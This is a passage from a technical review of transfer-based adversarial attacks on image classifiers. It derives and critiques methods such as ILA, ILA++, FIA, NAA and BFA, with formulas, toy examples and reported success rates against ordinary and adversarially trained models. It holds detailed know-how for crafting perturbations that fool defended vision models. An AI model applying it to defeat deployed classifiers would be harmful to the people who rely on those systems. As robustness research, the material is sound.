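These figures may overstate ILAP's performance somewhat, because Huang and colleagues label them as results for the best layer, which they define by performance on the victims. The comparison with TAP also changed after publication. In the ICCV version, TAP left Inception-v4 at 36.3% and ILAP lowered it by a further 21 points, to 15.2%. A later revision of the preprint reports that earlier versions had normalised the images incorrectly. In the corrected results, ILAP still improves on TAP, but by only about 5 points. Huang and colleagues had to write their own implementation of TAP because its code was not public. Their corrected figures are close to the 22.1% and 24.7% that Zhou and colleagues reported for TAP with the same surrogate and nearly the same budget,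 which is a good reason to trust them over the first set.

### Learning the guide from the whole path

ILAP takes its guide from only the last image of the baseline run, while *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) uses the whole run. A baseline attack with p steps produces p + 1 images, counting the clean one. For each image, the attacker can record the feature map hₜ and the loss lₜ, and so learn which feature changes went with which losses.

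Li and colleagues fit a linear model to these records. They look for one weight per activation, such that the weighted sum of the feature perturbation predicts the loss:

w* = argmin Σₜ (w · (hₜ − h₀) − lₜ)² + λ‖w‖².

This is ridge regression. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small. Without the second term the problem would have no unique answer, because a ten-step attack gives 11 records and the layer has far more activations than that. The solution has a closed form. If H is the matrix whose rows are the feature perturbations, and r is the list of losses, then

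w* = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀr.

The second run is the same as ILAP's, with w* in place of v. It maximises (h(x″) − h(x)) · w*, which is the loss the linear model predicts for the new image.

The formula is impractical to compute as written because the layer that Li and colleagues used in ResNet-50 has about 200,000 activations, so HᵀH would have some 40 billion entries. They avoid an inverse of this size with the Woodbury identity, which lets them invert a matrix with one row and column per record instead. (The identity as printed in the paper lacks the inverse sign on its left side.) An equivalent form of the solution is Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹r, where the matrix to invert is only 11 by 11.

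The calculation becomes simpler still if λ is very large. The weights then shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of

Hᵀr = Σₜ lₜ (hₜ − h₀),

and the sign step depends only on direction. The guide is now a sum of all the feature perturbations along the path, each multiplied by the loss at that point. If only the last image goes into the sum, the result is ILAP's guide, multiplied by a constant. ILAP is therefore a special case of the regression method.

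Using the whole path can change the guide. In the two-activation example, suppose the baseline attack took two steps, reaching the feature perturbation (1, 1) with a loss of 1 and then (3, 1) with a loss of 2. ILAP's guide is (3, 1). Summing the perturbations weighted by their losses gives 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (3, 1) = (7, 3), which puts relatively more weight on the second activation. The perturbations (4, 1) and (5, −2), which tied under ILAP, now score 31 and 29.

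Li and colleagues tested λ on CIFAR-100 with VGG-19 as the surrogate. The average attack success rate on four victims was 79.55% at λ = 10 and 79.38% in the limit of very large λ. Small values of λ did worse. They therefore used the simple sum in their main experiments. They also scaled each feature perturbation to length 1 before fitting, because the lengths ranged from near 0 to over 100. This made little difference in one test, where the success rate was 85.53% with scaling and 85.27% without.

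The time at which the baseline attack stops matters more. On CIFAR-100, I-FGSM examples transferred better the longer the attack ran. As guides for ILA, however, they were best after about 10 steps and got steadily worse after that. The regression method showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues infer that early images overfit the surrogate less. For the regression there is a further reason, since late images in a run are nearly identical and add little new information. Their result fits with the poor showing of MI-FGSM as a guide in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and their own ImageNet results repeat it. These are average attack success rates on ten victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε at 0.03, or about 8 out of 255:

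| Baseline attack | Alone | With ILA | With the regression guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| PGD | 29.01% | 57.64% | 60.79% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85% | 54.36% | 57.54% |
| TAP | 42.88% | 62.93% | 64.21% |

TAP is best in every column, but MI-FGSM is the second-best attack on its own and the worst guide, so the ranking in the first column does not predict the rankings in the other two.

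Most of the improvement in the table comes from ILA. With I-FGSM as the baseline, ILA adds 31 points, and the regression adds another 4. The regression adds less at larger budgets, where ILA already fools most victim models. At ε = 0.1, the rates are 94.89% for ILA and 95.08% for the regression. The regression adds almost no computing time, though. Making 100 examples on a GPU took 2.336 seconds with ILA and 2.340 seconds with the regression guide, because backpropagation takes up nearly all the time in both.

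### Does size matter, or direction?

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, extended this work and gave the regression method the name ILA++. They describe it as replacing everything in the surrogate above the chosen layer with a linear function, and suggest that this simplification may itself help transfer. On 5,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rates on ten victims were as follows:

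| ε (out of 255) | I-FGSM | ILA | ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.70% | 27.32% | 30.59% |
| 8 | 27.46% | 60.02% | 63.38% |
| 16 | 48.35% | 87.45% | 88.57% |

Success rates differed widely between victims, which the averages don't show. At ε = 8, ILA++ fooled VGG-19 on 75.4% of the images and Inception-v3 on 41.9%. It still beat ILA on all ten victims at all three budgets.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the size of the feature perturbation matters by dividing it by its own length, so that only its direction affected the objective. At ε = 8, the success rate of ILA++ fell from 63.4% to 25.7%, slightly below that of plain I-FGSM. At ε = 16, it fell from 88.6% to 31.5%, far below I-FGSM's 48.4%. A good direction is therefore of little use unless the attack also moves the features far in that direction. This is a problem for any version of ILAF that puts nearly all its weight on the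 cosine.

To test the role of direction, Guo and colleagues made guides from random noise. They added noise to the clean image several times, recorded the features and losses, and fitted the regression to them. At ε = 8, the resulting attack changed the features more than I-FGSM did (an average length of 2,078 compared with 1,921) but fooled the victim models less often (21.3% compared with 27.5%). Adding noise directly to the feature map produced an even worse guide, with a success rate of 12.3%. They conclude that the direction of the feature change matters as well as its size.

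At the largest budget, ε = 16, however, their guides from pixel noise reached 51.1%, slightly more than I-FGSM. With a large enough budget, a large feature change in a poorly chosen direction can match an ordinary attack on the output, which may help explain why NRDM's undirected distance sometimes works well. The 51.1% is still far below the 88.6% that ILA++ reaches with a guide from I-FGSM.

The form of regression matters less than whether it uses many activations. Support vector regression, which ignores small prediction errors, did about as well as ridge regression, with 64.0% at ε = 8. ElasticNet, which sets many of the weights to zero, reached only 50.1%, and this fell to 32.0% as Guo and colleagues made it set more of them to zero. A guide that relies on a few activations restricts the directions in which the attack can push.

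If the path of one baseline attack is a better guide than its last image, several paths should be better still. Li and colleagues had found signs of this when they pooled the records of I-FGSM and PGD. The success rate was 60.42% with I-FGSM alone, 60.79% with PGD alone, and 62.82% with both. Using support vector regression, Guo and colleagues raised the rate at ε = 8 from 64.0% to 66.1% by running PGD ten times from different random starting points. They did better with LinBP, a stronger baseline that treats some of the surrogate's nonlinear functions as linear when it computes gradients. LinBP alone had a success rate of 52.7%, and ten runs of it followed by ridge regression and the second stage reached 72.2%. Repeating the baseline ten times for every image adds computing time.

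## How does FIA decide which features to disrupt?

ILA takes its direction in feature space from an earlier attack, so it needs an existing adversarial example. FIA takes its direction from the clean image instead. Wang, Guo and colleagues designed FIA because they saw that undirected distortion wastes part of its pixel budget on features that the victim model doesn't have.

FIA gives every activation an importance weight, which measures how much the activation supports the correct label. The attack then lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

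### Averaging the gradient over masked copies

The obvious measure of support is a gradient. If ℓ(x) is the surrogate's logit for the correct label, then

Δ(x) = ∂ℓ(x) / ∂h(x)

has one entry for each activation, equal to the rate at which the logit rises as that activation grows. Cross-entropy would be a less direct measure, because it also depends on the scores of all the other labels.

Wang and colleagues considered this raw gradient too noisy. When they plotted it for a middle layer of VGG-16, it had isolated spikes and large values in parts of the picture away from the object, which they put down to peculiarities of the surrogate. To suppress them, they make N copies of the clean image, set a random share p of the pixels in each copy to zero, and combine the gradients:

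Δ̄ = (1/C) · Σₙ Δ(x ⊙ Mₙ).

Mₙ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. C is the length of the summed gradient, so Δ̄ has length 1. Δ̄ is the aggregate gradient, and its entries are FIA's importance weights. The usual settings are N = 30 and p = 0.3. The code that Wang and colleagues released expresses this p as a 0.7 probability of keeping each pixel.

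Dropping scattered pixels damages fine detail but leaves shapes and general texture intact. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the gradient on object features to stay much the same from copy to copy, while the gradient on surrogate-specific features fluctuates. Suppose an activation on the object has gradients of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 in four copies, and an activation on the background has gradients of 0.9, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.7. The two activations look equally important in the first copy, but over all four the average gradient is 0.8 for the object and zero for the background. If the fluctuations were independent and centred on zero, averaging 30 copies would shrink them by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

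The masked copies are not fully independent, since any two copies with 30% of their pixels missing still share about 49% of the original pixels. The argument also has a larger gap, because averaging removes whatever varies between masked copies of an image in a single network, while the attack needs to remove whatever varies between networks. For example, a surrogate might recognise ships partly by the water around them. It would respond to the water in all 30 copies, so the water would keep its weight even if the victim did not use it.

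### The objective, on two activations

With the weights in hand, FIA looks for

x′ = argmin Σᵢ Δ̄ᵢ · hᵢ(x′), with no pixel of x′ further than ε from x.

MI-FGSM does the minimising, with each step going against the gradient instead of along it.

Suppose the layer has two activations, with values (2, 1) and weights (0.8, −0.6). The loss is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. Moving the activations to (1.5, 1.5) weakens the one that supports the label, strengthens the one that opposes it, and lowers the loss to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Moving them to (2.5, 0.5) does the reverse and raises the loss to 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. Both moves cover a distance of 0.71, so they are equally good under NRDM's objective, which depends only on distance. The lowest loss possible at that distance is 0.29, reached by moving directly opposite the weight vector, so the move to (1.5, 1.5) is close to optimal.

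FDA would also favor (1.5, 1.5), because the first activation starts above the mean and the second below it. The two methods differ when a strong activation has little to do with the label, like the grass channel in the photograph of a dog on a lawn. FDA suppresses that channel, while FIA mostly leaves it alone if its weight is near zero.

The formula has a close relative in ILA. Subtracting the clean feature map changes the loss only by a constant, so FIA in effect maximises

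(h(x′) − h(x)) · (−Δ̄),

which is ILAP's dot product with −Δ̄ as the guide. FIA can therefore start from the clean image without random noise. Like ILAP, it also ignores sideways movement: adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activations in the example leaves the loss unchanged. The division by C makes no difference to the attack, because MI-FGSM rescales every gradient before using it.

In VGG-16, FIA's released code attacks a layer's activations just after the ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. The attack can therefore lower activations that support the label only to zero, though it can keep raising those that oppose it. Once an activation reaches zero, no gradient passes back through it, so the attack can make further progress only by changing other activations.

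### Results on ordinary victims

Wang and colleagues tested FIA alongside NRDM and FDA, using four surrogates and 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. When attacks were crafted on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 41.6% of the images and FIA on 83.5%. On ResNet-152, whose design is much less similar to Inception-v3's, the rates were 29.7% and 64.9%.

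For each surrogate, the table shows the attack success rate averaged over six normally trained victim models. PIDIM, the strongest competing method overall in this comparison, combines random resizing and padding with a rule that spreads each step over small patches of pixels.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | NRDM | PIDIM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 61.5% | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6% | 57.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
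| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 91.1% | 96.0% |

FIA beat PIDIM in 23 of the 24 pairings of surrogate and victim, losing by half a point when Inception-ResNet-v2 was the surrogate and Inception-v4 the victim. FIA's advantage depends heavily on the surrogate, ranging from 12.5 points over PIDIM on Inception-v3 to less than 2 on ResNet-152. VGG-16, the simplest of the four surrogates, gave the best transfer for every attack in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger networks give the attack a larger space to search, which makes it harder to avoid solutions that work only on the surrogate.

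FIA also requires more computation than a ten-step baseline because it needs 30 gradients for the weights before its own ten steps begin. Wang and colleagues argue that a graphics processor can compute these gradients as one batch, so the time need not grow in proportion. In a supplement, they also gave the other attacks 40 steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM's success rate on Inception-v4 then rose from 60.3% to 74.8%, and FIA's lead over it shrank from 23 points to 9. The attack with random resizing and padding alone rose from 64.6% to 77.3% on the same model. On ResNet-152, however, NRDM stayed at about 31%, less than half of FIA's rate.

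Wang and colleagues say the baselines tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit. In their results, MI-FGSM did get worse, falling from 41.6% to 37.3% on Inception-v4, but the feature attacks did not, and FDA gained 15 points on the same model. The extra steps helped NRDM and FDA much more on the Inception victims than on the ResNets, which suggests that undirected distortion works better when the victim resembles the surrogate.

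The same supplement compares FIA with a stronger baseline, SI-NI-TI-DIM, which keeps the ordinary output loss but combines four techniques: scaled copies of the image, a look-ahead form of momentum, averaging over shifted copies, and random resizing. With Inception-v3 as the source model, SI-NI-TI-DIM averaged 76.7% on the six victims, compared with FIA's 74.0%. FIA was slightly better on the two Inception-type victims and worse on the ResNets and VGGs. Combining the two methods raised the average to 88.6%. FIA's weights evidently add something that changes to the input don't, but enough of those changes can work about as well without a feature objective.

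Other groups have obtained similar figures for FIA. He, Li and colleagues (2022) reran it in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* and got 80.2% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 and 67.5% on ResNet-152. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got 83.2% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*. These tests used the same 1,000 images, so the agreement is good evidence that the original numbers are right but little evidence of how FIA performs on other images.

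### Results on defended victims

Five of the victim models underwent adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Two used examples from the network being trained. The other three also used examples from several other networks, a variant called ensemble adversarial training. The table includes one model of the first kind and two of the second. PITIDIM is PIDIM with averaging over shifted copies.

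| Surrogate and attack | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Ensemble-trained Inception-v3 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, MI-FGSM | 22.9% | 15.8% | 7.8% |
| Inception-v3, PITIDIM | 41.6% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| Inception-v3, FIA | 54.5% | 42.0% | 23.5% |
| Inception-v3, FIA + PITIDIM | 64.8% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| VGG-16, MI-FGSM | 64.3% | 64.3% | 45.0% |
| VGG-16, PITIDIM | 51.0% | 60.7% | 43.1% |
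| VGG-16, FIA | 87.8% | 86.0% | 70.8% |
| VGG-16, FIA + PITIDIM | 74.7% | 80.1% | 67.0% |

FIA greatly improved on MI-FGSM against all of them. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, though, PITIDIM did better than FIA on both ensemble-trained victims shown here. Adding PITIDIM to FIA helped a lot with Inception-v3 as the surrogate but hurt with VGG-16. Plain MI-FGSM on VGG-16 beat FIA on Inception-v3 in all three columns, so the choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the choice of attack.

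Wang and colleagues also ran FIA on four surrogates at once (two ResNets and two VGGs). Its success rates on the five defended victim models ranged from 75.8% to 90.9%, only 2 to 5 percentage points higher than with VGG-16 alone.

FIA alone fared worse against the three best defences from the 2017 competition. Its adversarial images, crafted on Inception-v3, succeeded 15.4% of the time against a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, compared with 5% for MI-FGSM and 51.0% for SI-NI-TI-DIM. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads its input, the rates were 24.2%, 7.8% and 45.1%, respectively. Combining FIA with SI-NI-TI-DIM raised the success rates against these two defences to 68.1% and 66.3%.

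### How much masking, and how many copies

Wang and colleagues varied the share of dropped pixels, p, from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of copies, N, from 5 to 40. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and tested each combination on two ordinary and two defended victim models. Dropping 20% to 30% of the pixels worked best against the ordinary models, compared with about 10% for the defended ones. Dropping half of the pixels sharply lowered the success rate, which they attribute to the loss of the image's structure. Using more copies helped at first, and then the gains levelled off.

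Averaging over the copies should produce this levelling off. Independent fluctuations would shrink to 45% of their original size with 5 copies, 18% with 30, and 16% with 40, but any part common to all the copies would remain regardless of their number.

Wang and colleagues used p = 0.3 against ordinary models and p = 0.1 against defended ones because the best value differs, so their results apply to an attacker who knows which kind the victim is. They also chose these values, and the layer to attack, based on success rates against victim models. An attacker with no stand-in victim to tune on would probably have somewhat lower success rates than those reported.

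A separate experiment tested whether the averaging matters or whether any gradient would do. It compared three objectives:

- the total absolute change in the feature map, with no weights;
- the change weighted by the raw gradient of the clean image;
- the change weighted by the aggregate gradient.

The aggregate gradient gave the highest success rate by a wide margin in every case. This is the most direct evidence for FIA's central step, because the second and third objectives differ only in the masking and averaging.

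The kind of distortion matters too. Wang and colleagues replaced the random mask with four other ways of altering the copies and attacked Inception-v4 from Inception-v3:

| How FIA alters the copies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random mask | 83.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.8% |
| Median filter | 62.5% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 60.2% |
| JPEG compression | 59.8% |

The last two are no better than NRDM, which reached 60.3% on the same pair in ten steps without any weights. Part of the explanation may be that a filter or compression routine with fixed settings produces the same image every time, so there is nothing to average unless the settings vary between copies. Gaussian noise does vary between copies, and it also preserves shapes and textures, yet it trails the mask by 18 points. The idea that object features survive distortion and surrogate-specific ones don't doesn't clearly explain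 a gap that large.

### Do the weights follow the object, and do networks agree on them?

Wang and colleagues claim that the aggregate gradient concentrates on the object and that this pattern holds across models. They support the first claim with plots for VGG-16, where the aggregate gradient looks cleaner than the raw gradient and lies more on the object. A proper measurement would be the share of the total weight that falls inside object outlines across many images, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports this number.

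The supplement has many heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a chosen label's score. FIA's adversarial examples move the highlighted regions off the object in both the surrogate and the victims, while older attacks usually do so only in the surrogate. Wang and colleagues picked these images at random from the test set, and they illustrate the transfer well. But they are weak evidence about the weights, because any attack that fools a victim is likely to disturb that victim's heat map for the correct label, whichever features the attack targeted.

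*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023) gives some support to Wang and colleagues' reasoning from a different kind of attack, which searches for image regions to drop so that the perturbation transfers better. The resulting masks mostly kept the foreground. The paper's explanation is that labels direct every network's training towards the object, while nothing directs networks to the same parts of the background. However, the evidence is again visual.

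Agreement between networks is harder to test, because the middle layers of Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 have different numbers of channels and there is no natural way to pair them. The supplement to *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* therefore compares aggregate gradients at the output layer, where the networks have the same dimensions. It computes them with the Random Patch Attack (RPA), a variant of FIA from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (2022) that alters small patches of each copy of the image instead of dropping single pixels. For each pair of the four networks tested, the cosine similarity between their aggregate gradients was between 0.076 and 0.103.

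A cosine of 0.1 is low in absolute terms, since it means that one direction accounts for only 1% of the squared length of the other. It is still more than chance, because unrelated directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero. For comparison, *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.024 between the gradients of surrogates and victims under a momentum attack. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that aggregate gradients agree better than ordinary gradients.

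The output-layer measurement also provides little evidence about the layers that FIA attacks. It isn't clear which gradient it compares, because the gradient of the correct label's logit with respect to the logits is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest in every network, so the cosine would be exactly 1. The supplement doesn't compare raw and aggregate gradients, which would test Wang and colleagues' claim by showing whether averaging makes two networks' gradients more similar.

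It does compare RPA's aggregate gradient with two other weighting schemes, and agreement and transfer rise together across the three. Agreement, measured by average cosine, was 0.078, 0.090 and 0.101, with RPA in the middle. When transferred from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v4, the corresponding attacks succeeded on 80.1%, 83.6% and 90.8% of images. Three schemes are too few to establish a relationship, but the order matches FIA's reasoning.

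The success rates show that FIA's weights are useful but don't explain why. Later researchers have mostly kept the weighting and tried to improve the weights. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues identify the weight matrix as crucial to transfer. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* argues that dropping individual pixels is a poor way to filter out surrogate-specific detail, because neighbouring pixels are so similar, and that the gaps left behind add noise. Zhang and colleagues raise the problem of saturation, in which the logit has levelled off and the gradient for an activation can be close to zero even though removing that activation entirely would change the prediction.

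### Weights that stay fixed while the image changes

FIA computes its weights once, before the attack begins, using masked copies of the clean image. He and colleagues object that the features change at every step, so the weights gradually stop fitting the image under attack. In the two-activation example, the weights at (2, 1) were (0.8, −0.6). Because the later layers are nonlinear, the true weights at (1.5, 1.5) might be (0.1, −0.9). FIA would still mainly lower the first activation, even though it hardly matters by then.

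Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, derive a stronger conclusion, that many pixel steps guided by feature importance in this way amount to roughly one step in feature space. By the chain rule, FIA's direction in feature space is −Δ̄ at every step, and only its translation into pixels changes.

He et al. found that updating the weights during the attack improved transfer over their own rerun of FIA. Fixed weights might still have an advantage, because a fixed direction can't follow local irregularities in the surrogate's later layers as I-FGSM does, and ILA does well with a fixed guide. But the result suggests that out-of-date weights hurt transfer more than this stability helps it, at least when the new gradients are also averaged over masked copies.

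## How did later attacks, from NAA to BFA, improve the weighting?

Most of FIA's successors keep its loss and are designed to improve the weights. FIA computes the weights by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the clean image, while later attacks use dimmed copies, noisy copies, copies with whole patches missing, or images from partway through an attack.

### NAA: attribution along a path

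Saturation can make an important activation look irrelevant. Suppose an activation in the surrogate responds to wheels and has a value of 10 on a photograph of a car. The score for "car" rises by one for each unit of this activation up to 4, then stays flat. The gradient at 10 is zero, yet without the wheels the score would be 4 lower. FIA's masking reveals the activation's importance only in masked copies where its value falls below 4.

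Zhang and colleagues designed the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) to measure the whole contribution. It starts from a reference image x₀, normally solid black, and brightens it in a straight line until it becomes the clean image x:

x(α) = x₀ + α(x − x₀), with α going from 0 to 1.

Let F be the surrogate's score for the correct label. Adding up the score's rate of change along the path gives its total change:

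F(x) − F(x₀) = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ dα,

where i runs over the pixels and the derivative is the one at x(α). If the black image scores close to zero, the total is roughly F(x). The pixels affect the score only through the chosen hidden layer, so the chain rule divides the total among that layer's activations. The share that belongs to activation j, its attribution, is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα.

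Here ∂F/∂hⱼ is the score's sensitivity to the activation, and dhⱼ/dα is how fast the activation rises as the picture brightens. The attributions in any layer add up to the total change in the score. If the wheel activation climbs steadily from 0 to 10, the sensitivity is 1 for the first 40% of the path and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is 4, the correct value.

In practice, NAA replaces the integral with an average over n evenly spaced images. Zhang and colleagues calculate dhⱼ/dα from the gradient of each activation with respect to the pixels, which would take nearly a million backward passes for each image on the path. To avoid this, they assume that the two factors in the integral have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages:

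Aⱼ ≈ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x₀)) · IAⱼ, with IAⱼ = (1/n) · Σₘ ∂F/∂hⱼ(xₘ).

Zhang and colleagues call IA the integrated attention. One backward pass per image now covers every activation.

They justify the assumption by noting that the sensitivity depends on the layers after the chosen one, while the rise depends on the layers before it. But both depend on the same image, so they can easily vary together. If the wheel activation rises steadily to 10 by the halfway point of the path and then stays there, it rises by 4 in the first fifth. If the score's sensitivity to it is 1 during that fifth and 0 afterward, the true attribution is 4. The average sensitivity over the whole path is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.2 × 10 = 2, half the true value.

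Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption even helps transfer, because an attack that modelled how the surrogate's early and late layers vary together would overfit to that relationship. They cite NAA's transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support, but they did not run the attack without the assumption. That test would not need a million backward passes, because the difference between the feature maps of neighbouring images on the path closely approximates dhⱼ/dα for every activation at once.

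### How NAA treats positive and negative attributions

An activation with a positive attribution supports the correct label, and one with a negative attribution opposes it. NAA's general loss handles the two groups separately:

Σ f₊(Aⱼ) over the positive attributions, minus γ · Σ f₋(−Aⱼ) over the negative ones.

Minimising the loss shrinks the support and strengthens the opposition. γ sets the weight of the opposition, and the functions f₊ and f₋ determine whether large attributions get disproportionate weight. For example, suppose the attributions are 4 and −1 and γ is 1. If both functions leave values unchanged, halving the 4 lowers the loss by 2, and doubling the −1 lowers it by 1. If both functions square the values, the same changes lower the loss by 12 and 3, so squaring shifts the attack further towards reducing the large attribution.

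None of this flexibility improved the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that transfer peaked at γ = 1. They also tried five functions for each group (logarithm, square root, linear, square and exponential), and the combination of two linear functions did best. The loss then reduces to

Σⱼ (hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(x₀)) · IAⱼ,

and since h(x₀) is a constant, this is FIA's loss with IA as the importance weights. With a black reference image, the images on the path are simply dimmed copies of the original. NAA in its recommended form is therefore FIA with dimming in place of masking. Zhang and colleagues also followed SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, when they implemented IA, so noise may contribute to its results as well.

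Although this change was small, it improved results considerably against defended models. Across all pairings of four surrogates with three undefended victims each, NAA averaged 81.4% and FIA 78.4%. Against five adversarially trained victims, NAA averaged 54.8% and FIA 44.2%.

Part of the second gap comes from a weak rerun of FIA. Using ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate and two ensemble-trained versions of it as targets, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 36.1% and 37.0% for FIA and just over 50% for NAA. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reported 43.1% and 44.2% for FIA on the same two target models in *DANAA*. With those FIA figures, NAA's lead would be about 7 points, half of what Zhang and colleagues found.

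### DANAA: a curved path

A straight line from black to the clean image passes through pictures that no attack would produce. Jin and colleagues replaced it with a path that starts at the clean image and moves by

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + r · sign(∇F(xₜ)) + noise ).

The weights come from the gradients along this path, and the derivation relies on the same zero-covariance assumption as NAA's. DANAA succeeded on 86.8% of the images when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, compared with 83.0% for NAA, and it led by up to 9.0 points on adversarially trained victim models.

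The settings cast doubt on the explanation that an adversarial path produces better weights. Jin and colleagues set the step r to 0.0025 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25. Before clipping, the noise typically moves a pixel about a hundred times as far as the gradient does, so the path resembles a series of noisy copies much more than the route of an attack. When they raised r to 0.25, making the gradient step as large as the noise, success rates fell on nearly all victims. More noise helped against ordinary victims, while less noise helped against defended ones, which matches what Wang, Guo and colleagues found when they varied the share of pixels that FIA drops.

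### RPA and SMP-Attack: masks made of patches

The Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks patches of several sizes, whereas FIA masks single pixels. Masking a patch can remove a whole fragment of texture, so an activation that depends on that fragment will vary between masked copies, and its gradients will partly cancel when averaged.

Regular patches cut across the outlines of objects. *SMP-Attack* (ICCV 2025) uses irregular patches that tend to follow those outlines, such as the edge of a dog's fur. It groups pixels by their closeness in position and colour, and two settings control the size of the patches and how strictly they keep a regular shape. RPA is the special case of this method in which colour has no influence, and FIA is the case in which every patch is a single pixel.

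In an experiment in the supplement that isolated the effect of the masks, with VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogates, patches that varied in both size and shape transferred better than four simpler kinds, including FIA's single pixels and RPA's regular patches. The masks explain only part of SMP-Attack's overall lead, however, because the attack also changes which layer it targets. It targets the surrogate's first layer in the first of its ten steps and a middle layer in the other nine, and adding this schedule to FIA, RPA and NAA improved them too.

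SMP-Attack's lead over RPA can also be small. VGG-16 first misclassified adversarial examples made with ResNet-152 after an average of 5.57 steps of FIA, 4.81 of RPA and 4.74 of SMP-Attack.

The attack in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also varies the copies, transforming each with two mixing operations, BlockMix and Self-Mix. It then averages the gradients and minimises the same weighted sum as FIA.

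### FMAA: weights that follow the image

The Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA), by He and colleagues, keeps FIA's masks but changes when it computes the weights. It repeats the masking and averaging as the image changes, and uses momentum to carry earlier weights into the new ones, much as MI-FGSM does with pixel gradients.

In the two-activation example, averaging the original weights, (0.8, −0.6), with the later ones, (0.1, −0.9), gives (0.45, −0.75), so the attack would focus more on the second activation without dropping the first. Momentum should also make the weights less dependent on which pixels the latest masks happen to hide, because it mixes in earlier weights.

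Computing FIA's 30 gradients at each of ten steps to update the weights would take 300 gradients in total, so FMAA's improvement over FIA could come from more up-to-date weights, averaging over more masks, or both.

### BFA: weights from the course of an attack

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks*, proposed the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA). According to a summary by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA changes FIA in two ways. It calculates the weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack on the surrogate. This is meant to suppress "white-box features", which are particular to the surrogate, and strengthen "black-box features", which other networks share. BFA also modifies FIA's loss to distinguish positive from negative factors.

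The attack therefore has three parts:

1. An iterative attack of the I-FGSM type runs on the surrogate and produces a series of partly altered images.
2. These images supply the importance weights for a hidden layer.
3. The main attack perturbs the features according to those weights, using the modified loss.

Wang, Ge and colleagues summarize these parts without giving a formula for the weights or the loss. Their summary doesn't specify how BFA combines the intermediate images, or whether it gives the two kinds of factor different sizes, functions or targets.

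The choice of images has a plausible rationale. I-FGSM overfits, so its images often fool the surrogate while most victims still classify them correctly. The features that still support the correct label in those images are therefore more likely to be ones the victims use. FIA's masked copies don't provide this information, because random masking damages shared and surrogate-specific features alike.

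Like BFA, ILA++ uses every image of a baseline run, but it uses them to find a useful direction and push the features further along it. BFA, if its weights work as intended, uses the run partly to identify what to avoid. ILA++'s success shows that the direction of a baseline attack transfers better than its finished examples do, so the features that I-FGSM disturbs can't all be specific to the surrogate.

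The change to the loss addresses a limitation of FIA's single sum, which treats lowering a supporting activation and raising an opposing one as interchangeable. Because a ReLU stops supporting activations from falling below zero, an attack can lower the sum by greatly raising a few opposing activations while leaving much of the support in place. A loss that treats supporting and opposing activations separately could prevent this. However, Zhang and colleagues separated them in NAA and found that weighting them equally worked best. Either BFA's separation works differently from NAA's, or the best balance depends on the weights.

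### Two tests of BFA that disagree

In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA did far better than FIA. For example, when transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, BFA succeeded on 84.8% of the images and FIA on 40.2%. They attribute BFA's performance to its separation of positive and negative factors. But they compared complete attacks, so their scores combine the effects of the loss and the weights.

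The supplement to *SMP-Attack* has a second test, with three surrogates. The table shows the average attack success rate on five or six ordinary victims and five adversarially trained ones. The table's averages leave out the surrogate, because the supplement's own averages include it for some attacks but not for others.

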